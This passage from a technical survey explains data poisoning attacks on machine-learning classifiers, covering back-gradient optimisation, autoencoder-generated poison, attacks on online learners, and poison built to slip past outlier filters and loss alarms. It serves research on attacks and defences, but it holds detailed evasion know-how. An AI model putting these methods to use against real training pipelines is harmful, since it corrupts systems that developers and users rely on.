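In the model with one parameter, H is 10 and M is −1. With a step size of 0.05, the rule makes each new derivative half the old one plus 0.05. The derivative is 0.05 after one step, 0.075 after two and 0.0875 after three, which is (1 − 0.5³)/10. The exact value is 0.1, and after ten steps the rule gives 0.0999.

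For a network that classifies images, applying the rule forwards would mean updating a table with a row for every parameter and a column for every pixel. It takes much less computation to work backwards from the end of training, because the attacker then needs only two lists of numbers. One of them, a, has an entry for each parameter, and the other, s, has an entry for each feature of the poison point:

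1. Train the model for T steps.
2. Set a to g, the gradient of the validation loss at the final parameters, and set s to zero.
3. Subtract η Mᵀ a from s.
4. Subtract η H a from a.
5. Undo one training step to recover the previous parameters, and return to step 3 until all T steps are undone.

At the end of the backward pass, s is the poisoning gradient. As with conjugate gradients, the difference between training gradients at two nearby parameter values approximates H a. The same difference in gradients with respect to the poison point approximates Mᵀ a. The backward pass therefore takes time proportional to T, as training does.

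In the one-parameter example, a starts at g and halves at every step. The steps add 0.05g, 0.025g and 0.0125g to s, for a total of 0.0875g, the same answer as before.

### Running the training backwards

The backward pass needs the parameters from every training step, in reverse order. Storing them all can take an enormous amount of memory. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) point out in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* that a large network's parameters might fill a gigabyte, and training might update them tens of thousands of times. They proposed recomputing the earlier parameters by running training in reverse.

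They developed the method to tune training settings, such as step sizes, but also applied it to training data. They started with ten blank images, one for each digit, and adjusted the pixels so that a model trained on them would classify 10,000 MNIST digits as well as possible. A poisoning attack uses the same derivative and moves the pixels in the opposite direction.

Maclaurin and colleagues reversed a version of gradient descent with momentum, in which a velocity built up from past gradients moves the parameters. Subtracting the last movement from the final parameters gives the previous parameters. The gradient at that point then gives the previous velocity, and the procedure repeats. This is exact in theory, but they report that it "fails utterly" on a computer. Every training step multiplies the velocity by a number below 1, such as 0.9, and rounding discards the last digits. The reverse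 pass repeatedly divides by this number, so the rounding errors grow exponentially. They solved the problem by saving only the discarded digits, which at 0.9 takes a two-hundredth of the memory needed to store the full history.

Muñoz-González and colleagues instead reversed plain gradient descent, which has no velocity. Undoing a step exactly requires the gradient at the parameters before it, which the attacker has not recovered yet, so their published algorithm uses the gradient at the current parameters. In the one-parameter model with c = 3, three training steps take w from 0 to 1.05, 1.575 and then 1.8375. Undoing those steps with the published algorithm gives 1.71, 1.51 and 1.21, whereas the true values are 1.575, 1.05 and 0.

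The error is harmless here because H and M do not depend on the parameters in this model. In a neural network they do, so an error in the retraced path makes the gradient somewhat wrong, though smaller training steps reduce the error. Muñoz-González and colleagues say an attacker can trace back gradient descent with a fixed step size exactly, but Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, classify it as non-reversible.

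Reversal was hardly necessary for most of the 2017 experiments. The network that Muñoz-González and colleagues trained on spam has fewer than 600 parameters, so storing their values at all 200 training steps would take fewer than 120,000 numbers.

Engstrom and colleagues avoid reversal. Their algorithm saves the parameters at a few points during training and recreates the steps in between by training again from the nearest saved point. This works only if the attacker fixes all randomness in training, such as the order of the examples. The gradient is exact, and memory use grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. They have used the algorithm on models with up to two billion parameters.

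### How many steps are enough

Stopping after three training steps underestimates the derivative in the one-parameter model by an eighth. This error alone would matter little, since the attacker mainly needs to know which way to move the point. But stopping early also affects g, which can reverse the direction in which the attacker moves it.

With c = 3 again, three training steps from w = 0 bring the model to w = 1.8375, below the ideal value of 2. Lowering c would move it further from 2, so the gradient points towards a lower c. The fully trained model, however, is at w = 2.1, so the attacker should raise c. An attacker who relies on three steps ends at c = 0 instead of the far more damaging c = 10. The gradient points in the right direction after five steps, or after only one if training starts from the clean model, w = 2.

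More steps do not always give a better derivative. In *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026) prove that, for training problems with a single solution, the derivative through the training steps eventually converges to the exact one but may first move away from it. This can happen when H and M change along the path, because the early steps contribute values computed far from the solution. The one-parameter model does not have this problem because its H and M are constant, so the error halves with every step. Mehmood and colleagues recommend leaving the early steps out of the derivative or starting each training run from the previous solution.

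Leaving out early steps also saves memory. According to *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (2018), the resulting error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps kept if the training loss curves upwards in every direction around the solution. A neural network's loss may not meet this condition. Leaving out steps causes a significant error in large-scale problems, especially if memory allows only a few steps, according to *Memory-Efficient Gradient Unrolling for Large-Scale Bi-level Optimization* (2024).

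Muñoz-González and colleagues shortened the training itself and differentiated through all of it. They chose the number of steps to obtain stable gradients, using between 60 and 200 depending on the model and the data. We can't determine from the later theory whether that was enough for their convolutional network.

### Results on spam, ransomware and digits

The first experiments used two datasets with binary features. Spambase contains 4,601 emails, each described by the presence or absence of 54 words. The other dataset contains 530 samples of ransomware and 549 harmless programs, each described by 400 features of its behaviour. The attack targeted logistic regression, an older linear classifier called Adaline, and a neural network with one hidden layer of ten units.

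Each model trained on only 100 clean examples. The attacker had another 400 for validation, knew everything about the victim model, and added up to 20 poison points, equal to 20% of the clean set or about 17% of the poisoned training set. The results are averages over ten random splits of the data.

On Spambase, an attacker controlling 15% of the training data raised the linear models' error to as much as 30% and the network's to as much as 25%. The network looked slightly more robust there, but on the ransomware data it was about as vulnerable as the linear models. Muñoz-González and colleagues conclude that attackers can significantly compromise neural networks by controlling a small fraction of the training data. This conclusion rests on results from a network with ten hidden units, and 15% is small only relative to the rest of the training set.

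The digit experiments used all ten MNIST classes, whereas previous gradient attacks had handled only two at a time. The attack targeted a logistic regression model trained on 1,000 images. Adding 60 poison images, just under 6% of the total, almost doubled the model's error. Random label flipping did much less damage. The errors increased by similar amounts for all digits, although 5s were somewhat easier to poison.

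In an error-specific version, the attacker wanted the model to classify 8s as 3s. The validation set contained only 8s, all labelled "3", and the poison points started as 3s and 8s with their labels swapped. With 40 poison images, less than 4% of the total, the error on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, mostly because the model classified them as 3s.

The attacker had included no correctly labelled digits to protect the other classes, yet only the error on 3s rose noticeably, and the rise was small. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe this as an availability attack on a particular set of samples, although the classifier otherwise works normally, as it would after an integrity attack.

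### Ten points against a convolutional network

The 2017 paper's only experiment on a deep network had a negative result, although its title refers to the poisoning of deep learning algorithms. Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked an off-the-shelf convolutional network, a type that scans an image with small filters and learns what the filters should detect. They restricted the task to the digits 1, 5 and 6 and used 1,000 training images. They added ten poison images, just under 1% of the total, adjusted them one at a time in two rounds, and repeated the experiment on five splits of the data.

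The poison raised the network's error slightly, but not significantly. Random label flips had no substantial effect either. In the same set-up, ten computed points raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while ten random flips raised it to 2.1%.

The poison images for logistic regression were visibly altered, but those for the convolutional network were indistinguishable by eye from the originals. The researchers compare the latter to adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that cause a trained network to make mistakes. Unlike adversarial examples, however, these images hardly worked, and they may have looked unchanged because the optimisation barely moved them from their starting points.

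Muñoz-González and colleagues say that deep networks seem more resilient in this simple case, but they name the lack of an extensive evaluation as the main limitation of their work.

### Poison computed for another model

An attacker who does not know the victim's algorithm has to compute the poison on a surrogate model. Muñoz-González and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to test whether such poison transfers to a different model. In their spam and ransomware experiments, the attacker still had the victim's training data but computed the poison on one of the three models and used it against another.

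Poison computed for one linear model worked about as well on the other, and did less but still noticeable damage to the small neural network. Poison computed for the network did much less damage to the linear models. On the digits, transfer failed in both directions. Poison for logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network, and the network's poison harmed logistic regression about as much as random label flips, which is unsurprising because the poison images were nearly unaltered and carried wrong labels.

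In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) followed up by studying linear and nonlinear classifiers. They found that transfer depends mainly on how vulnerable the victim model already is and how complex the surrogate is.

Poison from a complex surrogate does not have to transfer badly. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, tested a newer gradient attack on the full ten-class MNIST task, with poison equal to 3% of the clean training set. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each victim lost:

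| Surrogate used to compute the poison | Logistic regression as victim | Three-layer network as victim | Convolutional network as victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Three-layer network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

Poison computed for the convolutional network worked on all three victims, and it harmed logistic regression more than the poison computed for logistic regression did. The 2017 failure to transfer from a nonlinear to a linear model was therefore probably due more to weak poison than to any general barrier between the two kinds of model. However, poison computed for the three-layer network hardly affected logistic regression, as in the earlier results, so an attacker who has to guess the victim's model cannot count on transfer.

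### Why the convolutional network seemed resilient

The small number of poison points cannot fully explain the negative result, because the same number doubled the error of logistic regression. A network may still need more poison points than a linear model. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in their survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that deep networks can memorise outliers or poisoned samples without getting much worse on ordinary ones.

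There is good evidence that networks tolerate false labels in this way. When Lu and colleagues added one mislabelled digit for every clean one, the accuracy of their two networks fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. But this only shows that the networks are robust to crude poison. An attacker who can compute a good gradient might do more damage.

Lu and colleagues also ran the 2017 attack on the full MNIST task, which makes it possible to compare two ways of optimising the poison on the same networks. The poison again equalled 3% of the clean set. Losses of accuracy are in percentage points:

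| Victim | Clean accuracy (%) | Loss, label flipping | Loss, back-gradient | Loss, 2022 attack | Hours, back-gradient | Hours, 2022 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35 | 1.52 | 2.53 | 2.79 | 27 | 1.1 |
| Three-layer network | 98.04 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 | 239 | 15 |
| Convolutional network | 99.13 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 2,153 | 75 |

The back-gradient attack on the convolutional network took 2,153 hours, or about three months, and did almost no damage. It took that long mostly because it computed the poison points one after another. The 2022 attack did roughly twelve times as much damage to the same type of network at the same poisoning fraction, which suggests the older attack was far from the best possible.

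The newer attack uses the formula with H⁻¹ that Muñoz-González and colleagues had considered impractical for neural networks. Lu and colleagues evaluate it with conjugate gradients, without training to an exact minimum. They describe back-gradient optimisation as differentiating through a limited number of training steps, and their own method as the limit when that number goes to infinity. The two attacks also differ in other ways, including how they produce and label the poison, so the comparison does not prove that the gradient alone explains the difference in results.

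Even the stronger attack lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 1.11 points, compared with 2.79 for logistic regression, so the network seems to have been harder to poison. Lu and colleagues also found, in a test on 1s and 7s with the poisoning fraction fixed at 3%, that both the back-gradient attack and the 2012 attack became less effective as the training set grew. The effects that Muñoz-González and colleagues measured with 100 or 1,000 training examples therefore probably overstate what the same fraction of poisoned data would do to a model trained on more examples.

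Engstrom and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that poor optimisation was the cause. They found that even exact gradients through ordinary network training are often infinite and generally useless for improving the training data. A slight change in the data can alter the trained network so erratically that the gradient at one point is of little use for predicting what happens a short distance away. They therefore changed the network and its training so that the outcome responds more smoothly to changes in the data, for instance by averaging neighbouring values where the original network takes their maximum.

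With these changes, Engstrom and colleagues poisoned a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Replacing 1,000 of the 40,000 training images (2.5%) reduced its accuracy from 92% to 78%, whereas the best previous attack reduced it by less than one percentage point under the same conditions. An attacker cannot make the victim use a smoother training procedure, so the researchers also trained a standard version of the network on the same poisoned data. Its accuracy still fell from 92.8% to 82.6%.

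That experiment used different images, a different network and two and a half times the poisoning fraction of the 2017 test, so we don't know how ten well-chosen points would have affected the original convolutional network. But it makes the 2017 result hard to regard as evidence that deep networks are safe from this kind of attack.

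## The 2017 autoencoder method for generating poison quickly

Back-gradient optimisation can take months to compute poison for a convolutional network. In *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017) proposed training a second neural network to produce the poison instead. They report generating poison up to 239 times faster than a method that estimates a gradient for each poison point.

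The 2017 method also targets a different kind of victim, a model that has finished its original training and keeps updating on new data. The attacker can insert any example with any label, and knows the network's structure and exact weights.

### Nudging one pixel at a time

When a poison point c arrives, the victim takes one training step on it:

w′ = w − η ∇ℓ(w, c)

Here w is the current weights, η is the step size and ℓ is the loss on the poison point alone. This is back-gradient optimisation with T = 1. The current weights do not depend on c, so H drops out and the poisoning gradient is −η Mᵀ g, where g is the gradient of the loss on normal data after the update.

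Yang and colleagues considered M too difficult to compute for a neural network. Their first attack, the direct gradient method, therefore finds the gradient by trial:

1. Take a real image, give it a wrong label and update the model on it.
2. Measure the updated model's total loss on a group of normal images.
3. Add a small amount to one pixel of the poison image, update the model again and note how the loss changes. Do the same for every other pixel.
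4. Move each pixel a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Repeat until the loss hardly changes.

For an MNIST image, one round with a group of 1,000 normal images takes 784 model updates and 784,000 loss calculations. A CIFAR-10 image takes about three million loss calculations, and each one is slower if the network is larger.

Back-gradient optimisation, also published in 2017, avoids most of this work by approximating the product Mᵀ g without calculating M. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, point out that modern software can compute such higher-order derivatives automatically, which usually adds two to five times the computation of a forward pass. The direct gradient method is therefore a slow baseline, and a generator that beats it is not necessarily faster than a well-implemented gradient attack.

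### The autoencoder and its reward

The second attack uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it from them. For MNIST, its layers have 784, 200, 200 and 784 units. Because the middle layers are narrow, the autoencoder has to keep the main features of an image and drop the rest. The attacker trains it in advance and then uses it to redraw the poison image in every round:

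1. Update the victim model on the current poison image.
2. Run a group of normal images through the updated model. Record their total loss and the gradient of that loss with respect to the normal images.
3. Compare the total loss with that of the previous round. The difference is the reward.
4. Weight the gradient by the reward and use the result to update the autoencoder.
5. Pass the poison image through the autoencoder to get the next version, and repeat until the loss stops rising noticeably.

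The reward reinforces the last change to the autoencoder if the victim model's loss on normal data has risen, and the change counts as a mistake if the loss has fallen. Each round needs only one update of the victim model, however many pixels the image has.

Yang and colleagues say that this calculates the missing second derivative implicitly, but that seems overstated. The gradient in step 2 shows how the normal images would have to change to raise the loss, whereas the poisoning gradient shows how the poison image would have to change. Only the reward links the poison to its effect on the victim, and it is a single number for the whole image, so the method is closer to guided trial and error than to gradient ascent.

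Yang and colleagues took the idea from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator makes artificial examples and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Their method is not a GAN in the usual sense, because the victim model, which they call the discriminator, does not classify images as real or artificial. *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues, 2019) does use a discriminator for that purpose, alongside the generator and the victim.

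Zhao and colleagues describe the 2017 method as aiming for a generator that can produce unlimited poison. However, the published algorithm returns one image at a time, and the reported times are per image. Zhao and colleagues add that alternating between updating the generator and the victim made training unstable, a problem that a later autoencoder attack on whole training sets addressed.

### The reported speed and damage

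The victim for MNIST was a small network with 64 hidden units and an accuracy of 96.82%, and the victim for CIFAR-10 was LeNet, an early convolutional network, with an accuracy of 71.20%. The table shows the lowest accuracy each victim fell to, so smaller numbers mean more damage. Random guessing among ten classes is right about 10% of the time.

| Data | Normal images in the group | Seconds per point, autoencoder | Seconds per point, direct gradient | Accuracy left (%), autoencoder | Accuracy left (%), direct gradient |
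|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 3.88 | 345.85 | 16.59 | 8.84 |
| MNIST | 100 | 3.41 | 36.18 | 17.03 | 9.64 |
| MNIST | 10 | 3.84 | 4.18 | 16.41 | 9.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 14.40 | 3,447.8 | 20.74 | 20.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 11.69 | 580.70 | 20.88 | 20.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 12.56 | 259.60 | 23.40 | 20.81 |

The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) repeats the autoencoder's speed-up of 239 times, which comes from CIFAR-10 with a group of 1,000 images. Yang and colleagues typically used 100 images, for which the speed-up is about 50 times. On MNIST with ten images, the two methods take nearly the same time and the direct gradient method does more damage, so an attacker would have little reason to use the autoencoder on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder is at least 20 times faster in every setting and does about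 as much damage in all but the smallest group.

Starting from a real digit with a wrong label damaged the model faster than starting from random noise. After optimisation, a 5 labelled "6" still resembled a 5, while noise labelled "6" had become a blurry 6. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the noise to become something very unlike a 6. They suggest that the most harmful image may share the overall structure of its labelled class but have very different features.

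### Updating a deployed model

The gradient attacks in the previous two sections assume that the victim trains on clean and poisoned data together, so the clean examples counteract the poison throughout training. A deployed model that learns from new data instead starts from its current weights and updates them on whatever arrives. Its old training data no longer influence these updates unless the developer mixes them in again.

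In the one-parameter model, retraining on the nine clean points and the most harmful poison point, c = 10, raises w from 2 to 2.8. If the victim instead updates the trained model on the poison point alone, with a step size of 0.5, each step moves w half of the remaining distance to 10, so w reaches 6 after one step, 8 after two and 9 after three. If the next three points are clean, with the value 2, w falls to 5.5, 3.75 and then 2.875.

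The damage to an updated model thus depends on the step size and on what arrives before and after the poison. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) tested where an attacker should intervene in a stream of 400 examples used to train linear classifiers. An attacker interested only in the final model altered mostly examples near the end when the step size was constant or shrank slowly, but examples near the start when it shrank quickly, since later ones then hardly moved the model. They recommend learning methods in which no model depends heavily on a few examples, such as averaging the weights over many steps, but they did not test this defence.

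Yang and colleagues' victim model is extremely dependent on a few examples because it updates on one poison image and no clean data. Their algorithm as printed applies each new version of the poison to the original weights, so the accuracies in the table would come from a single update on a single image. But they also describe a model that deteriorates gradually as it updates itself, which suggests that the damage may build up over the rounds. It is unclear from the paper which happened.

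One result suggests that the training steps were very large. In the MNIST runs with a group of 100, accuracy fell from 96.82% to about 70% after the first image, a mislabelled digit that the attacker had not yet optimised. Pang and colleagues measured how such damage depends on update size, using a larger network trained on CIFAR-10 to 83.38% accuracy. One update on a poisoned batch left accuracy at 83.32%. Multiplying the loss on that batch by 10, which makes the update about ten times as large, reduced accuracy to 65.28%, and multiplying it by 50 reduced accuracy to 10.18%, about the level of guessing. The two experiments differ in many ways, but a large drop after one update may reflect the size of the step as much as the quality of the poison.

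These results therefore cannot be compared with those for a fixed poisoning fraction. One image makes up 100% of the data in its own update but close to 0% of all the data the model has trained on. Pang and colleagues describe the same ambiguity, noting that two passes over fully poisoned data after 40 passes over clean data amount to 4.76% of everything fed into the model. Engstrom and colleagues' attack left a CIFAR-10 classifier at 78% accuracy and the autoencoder left one at about 21%, but the first classifier trained on a dataset that was 97.5% clean. The autoencoder's poison has not been shown to do noticeable harm when that much of the data is clean.

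Yang and colleagues themselves expect the effect to be weaker in practice, where developers regularly retrain networks on a much larger scale. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, calculate how much clean data help when an attacker alters the labels in a stream. For a simple linear model, they derive where the model settles on average, on a scale from 0 (clean behaviour) to 1 (the attacker's target):

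d = 1 / (1 + C · P / (ρP + 2))

P is the number of examples in each update, ρ is the share the attacker controls, and C is the penalty the attacker assigns to altering labels. When C = 1 and the attacker controls every example, d is 0.75 if the victim updates on one example at a time, and approaches 0.5 as the batch size grows. If the attacker controls only a tenth of a very large batch, d falls to about 0.09. The formula assumes that the attacker doesn't compensate for the clean examples.

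When the attacker's target is the opposite of the truth, accuracy collapses as d passes about one half. Margiotta and colleagues saw similarly abrupt collapses with real images, in tests of distinguishing 1s from 7s and cats from dogs. The 2017 experiments updated the model on single poison points, which is close to the best case for an attacker.

Another favourable assumption is that the attacker knows the model's exact weights. This is realistic in federated learning, where a server sends the current model to many devices and each computes an update from its own data. For other deployed models, the attacker would usually have to rely on a surrogate. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) still assumes that the attacker knows the current model. However, attackers do not always need full knowledge. In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning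 In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn a series of tasks without keeping old examples. An attacker with data for only one task and no access to the model could disrupt both old and new tasks using standard image corruptions.

### An alarm based on the loss

Yang and colleagues also propose a way to detect their attack. The training program records a warning whenever the loss on a new example exceeds a threshold. After a certain number of warnings, it measures accuracy on a validation set, then raises an alarm if the accuracy is abnormal or resets the count if it is normal. This takes little extra computation, because training calculates the loss anyway.

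On MNIST, every poisoned example had a clearly higher loss than any normal one, even when the poisoned inputs were random noise. The alarm catches this poison because the attack depends on high loss. The victim's weights move in proportion to the gradient of the loss on the poison point, and with the usual loss functions this gradient is small if the model already predicts the point's label confidently. A false label produces the large gradient the attacker needs, but also the high loss that triggers the alarm. The autoencoder's reward depends only on the loss on normal data, so its training does not keep the loss on the poison image low.

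The researchers tested the alarm only on MNIST. Their CIFAR-10 model misclassified almost three in ten ordinary images, and many of these would probably have had a high loss too. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) found a similar limit for filters that inspect each incoming example. The filters worked well when the classes were easy to separate, but an attacker could do more damage on harder problems.

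The alarm may also react too late. The program checks accuracy only after several warnings, but the printed algorithm implies that one image can ruin the model, and one image triggers only one warning. Refusing to train on any example with a high loss would prevent the harmful update, but it would also discard unusual legitimate examples, which are the most useful for training.

To avoid the warnings, an attacker would have to change the reward to penalize high loss on the poison image. Each image would then move the weights less, so the attacker would need many more images, and an accuracy check could still detect the gradual decline.

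Pang and colleagues designed an attack that hides this decline. Over many updates, the attacker keeps accuracy nearly normal while steering the weights so that training on one particular batch will harm performance on everything else. In a simulation of federated learning, 1,000 such updates left a CIFAR-10 model at 82.09% accuracy. One more update, on a clean, correctly labelled batch, reduced it to 27.66%. An accuracy check before that batch would have shown little wrong, and the batch would probably not have triggered an unusual number of warnings.

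That attacker could alter the updates directly. When Pang and colleagues allowed only small changes to the training images, the largest drop in accuracy from one update was about 12 percentage points.

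## Outlier filters, certified bounds and attacks built to pass them

A loss-based alarm checks how badly a model handles each new example. Developers who train on a fixed dataset can instead remove outliers before training, which is called data sanitisation. This works against many gradient attacks because the poisoned examples tend to lie far from the real data.

Gradient ascent pushes a poison point away from the clean data, as in the attack on linear SVMs, because a more distant point has more influence. In the one-number model, a filter that keeps only points in the range [0, 4] cuts the greatest loss from 0.32 to 0.02. To get back to 0.32, the attacker would need six poison points at 4 instead of one at 10.

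### Sphere and slab filters

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied two filters for data with two classes. Both use the centroid of each class, the average of its examples. Write μ for the centroid of the class on a point's label and μ′ for the centroid of the other class. The filters keep a labelled point x under these conditions:

sphere filter: ‖x − μ‖ ≤ r

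slab filter: |(x − μ) · (μ − μ′)| ≤ s

The sphere filter discards points that are too far from their class centroid in any direction. Real examples differ from their centroid in many ways that have nothing to do with their class, such as the slant of a handwritten digit, so the sphere has to be wide. An attacker can then move a poisoned point the full radius in the one direction that affects the classification. The slab filter partly prevents this by measuring distance only along the line between the two class centroids.

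The developer chooses the thresholds r and s for each class, for example to remove 30% of the data. Because both filters use the labelled class, they can also catch a typical 4 labelled "0" if the two classes are far enough apart.

### A limit on the damage from any poison

Testing a filter against known attacks cannot rule out a better attack. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore calculate a limit that holds for every set of poison points that passes the filter. The argument goes as follows:

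1. With enough training data, the loss on new examples is close to the average loss on the clean training data.
2. A loss is never negative, so adding the loss on the poison can only raise the total. A limit on the total is therefore also a limit on the clean loss.
3. The victim picks the parameters with the lowest total loss, so the total cannot exceed what it would be at any other parameters w.

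At fixed parameters w, the poison adds the most if every poison point sits wherever the loss is highest. This gives the limit:

U(w) = average clean loss at w + ε × highest loss at w of any point that passes the filter

Here ε is the number of poison points divided by the number of clean points. Every w gives a valid limit, so the defender looks for the w that minimizes U(w). The algorithm alternates between finding the worst point for the current w and adjusting w to reduce the combined loss. The worst points it finds also form an attack. If the loss is convex, the total loss under this attack approaches the limit as the number of poison points grows.

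In the one-number model, U(w) is smallest at w = 2, where the worst points that pass the filter are 0 and 4. With one poison point for every nine clean ones, the limit is 1/9 × ½ × 2², or about 0.22, leaving out the part of the clean loss that no model could avoid. The true maximum is 0.02. The limit is so loose because it includes the loss on the poison, and a single number cannot fit both the poison and the clean data. An SVM often can fit both, and in the image experiments the trained model fitted the poison almost perfectly except when there was very little of it, so step 2 barely loosened the limit.

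The result assumes that the training data is representative of new data, that the filter doesn't remove clean examples that matter to the model, and that the attacker can't influence the filter. It also assumes a convex loss, which excludes neural networks. The calculation requires the clean data, which a developer facing a real attack doesn't have, so Steinhardt and colleagues present it as a way to assess a defence at the design stage.

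### Why text was easier to poison than images

Steinhardt and colleagues first tested filters that use the true centroids, which no real developer has. They trained SVMs to distinguish 1s from 7s in MNIST and dogs from fish in Dogfish, adding poison equal to 30% of the clean set. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so an upper bound on the average hinge loss is also an upper bound on the error rate. The certified bounds were 7% for the digits and 10% for Dogfish. None of the attacks they tried pushed the error above 4%. The attack generated along with the bound did more damage than label flipping or ordinary gradient ascent.

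Results were much worse on text. On IMDB, a collection of 25,000 reviews labelled positive or negative, adding poison equal to 3% of the clean set raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the poison had to pass filters that used the true centroids.

The IMDB data have 89,527 features, one for each word, and most words reveal little about whether a review is positive. They still add to the distance between a review and the centroid of its class, so the filter has to accept a very large region. Because this region is large and the centroids of the two classes are close together, an attacker has plenty of room to move the boundary. In the digit data, the classes are far apart and the permitted region is small by comparison. This fits the later finding by Suya and colleagues that well-separated classes with little variation resist poisoning.

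The limits for text are also less precise because the calculation allows fractional word counts, although real counts must be whole numbers. This makes the limit higher than it needs to be. The attacker then has to round the counts, which weakens the attack. The real worst case lies somewhere in the wide gap between the limit and what the rounded attack achieves.

### When the poison shifts the filter

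A real developer has to estimate the centroids from data that may already contain poison. Suppose the filter in the one-number model keeps every point within 2 of the average. With the clean average of 2, it accepts values up to 4. But three poison points at 4.67 raise the average of all twelve points to 2.67, so the filter accepts them. It also discards any clean point below 0.67, which moves the model further in the attacker's direction.

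For SVMs, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets when the poison was at most 5% of the clean set. At 30%, an attack designed to move the centroids raised the error on the digits from 1% to 40%, compared with a limit of 7% for filters with the true centroids. On Dogfish, the error reached 22%. The poison shifted one centroid, which rotated the slab until the filter accepted points well outside the region it would have allowed on clean data.

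An attacker who can add poison equal to 30% of the clean set, or about a quarter of all the training data, is unusually powerful. The more practical question is whether a small amount of poison can also get past the filters.

### Poison designed to pass five filters

It can, as Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, showed a year later. They limited the poison to 3% of the clean set and tested it against five filters, each fitted to the poisoned data and set to remove 5% of each class:

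- the sphere filter and the slab filter
- a loss filter, which trains a model on all the data and discards the points it fits worst
- a nearest-neighbour filter, which discards points that are far from their fifth-closest neighbour
- a projection filter, which finds the main directions in which the data vary and discards points that lie far outside them

The attacker gets past the last three by putting the poison in a few tight clusters. Each poison point then has other poison points as close neighbours, even if the cluster is far from the real data. The cluster is also more likely to lie along the data's main directions of variation. Finally, fitting the cluster reduces the training loss more than fitting a single isolated point would, because a model that fits one of the cluster's points fits them all.

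Clustering the poison does not weaken the attack in this setting. Koh and colleagues prove that two distinct points, one for each label, can produce any trained model that a more varied set of poison could. In an SVM, a point with a positive hinge loss shifts the weights during training in proportion to its features, so ten such points with the same label have the same effect as ten copies of their average. If the filter accepts a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), it accepts the average too. The victim could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

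The sphere and slab filters are harder to manipulate because a 3% share of poison barely moves the centroids, so the attacker treats the filters as constraints instead. In one version of the attack, the attacker follows the poisoning gradient −Mᵀ H⁻¹ g as before, but after every step moves the point back to the nearest position that both filters accept.

A faster version avoids this gradient. The attacker first picks decoy parameters, which define a model that does badly on test data but still fits the clean training data reasonably well. Training on the clean data plus some wrongly labelled test examples gives suitable candidates. The attacker then looks for poison that would lead the victim to learn this model. The equation that makes implicit differentiation possible, ∇J(ŵ, c) = 0, is now much easier to use because w is known and only c has to be found. In the one-number model, an attacker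 who wants w = 2.2 solves 10w − 18 − c = 0 and gets c = 4, without retraining.

On the Enron email dataset, this method took 27 seconds to find poison that raised the error to 17%, while the gradient method took 286 minutes. A third attack, based on the algorithm of Steinhardt and colleagues, also uses decoy parameters and did slightly more damage. The table gives the highest error that Koh and colleagues report for an SVM when the poison equals 3% of the clean set. For each attack, they count only the result against the most effective filter.

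| Data | Clean training examples | Features | Error without poison (%) | Error with poison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7 | almost unchanged |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3 | 8 |
| Enron | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9 | 23.7 |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9 | 29.2 |

The outlier filters gave some protection. Older attacks that ignored them failed, and with no defence, Suya and colleagues measured an increase in error of more than thirty percentage points on Enron at the same poisoning fraction, although their attacks and set-up differed. But a spam filter that misclassifies almost a quarter of all email is hardly worth having, and the attack added only about 124 emails, or 3% of the clean set.

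Decoy parameters also help the attacker get past the loss filter, because the attacker can require the poison to have a low loss under the decoy model. Without this requirement, the third attack reached an error of only 10% on Enron. Poison can therefore have a low loss once the victim has trained on it. Yang and colleagues' alarm measures the loss before the model has trained on an example, so it would probably still go off, but it requires a model that was clean beforehand.

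Stronger regularisation, which corresponds to a smaller C in an SVM, generally made the damage worse when the sphere filter was the defence, even though it limits the influence of each training example. Koh and colleagues suggest that a more restricted model is less able to fit the poison and the clean data at the same time, and ends up fitting the clean data badly.

These attackers know the clean training data, the test data and the victim's training procedure. When the victim used a different loss function or made only a single pass over the data, the attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter reduced the damage significantly. The experiments cover only linear models, and Koh and colleagues leave open whether the attacks would work on neural networks. A person might also notice the poisoned emails, since their word counts need not correspond to any grammatical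 sentence.

### Splitting the data and voting

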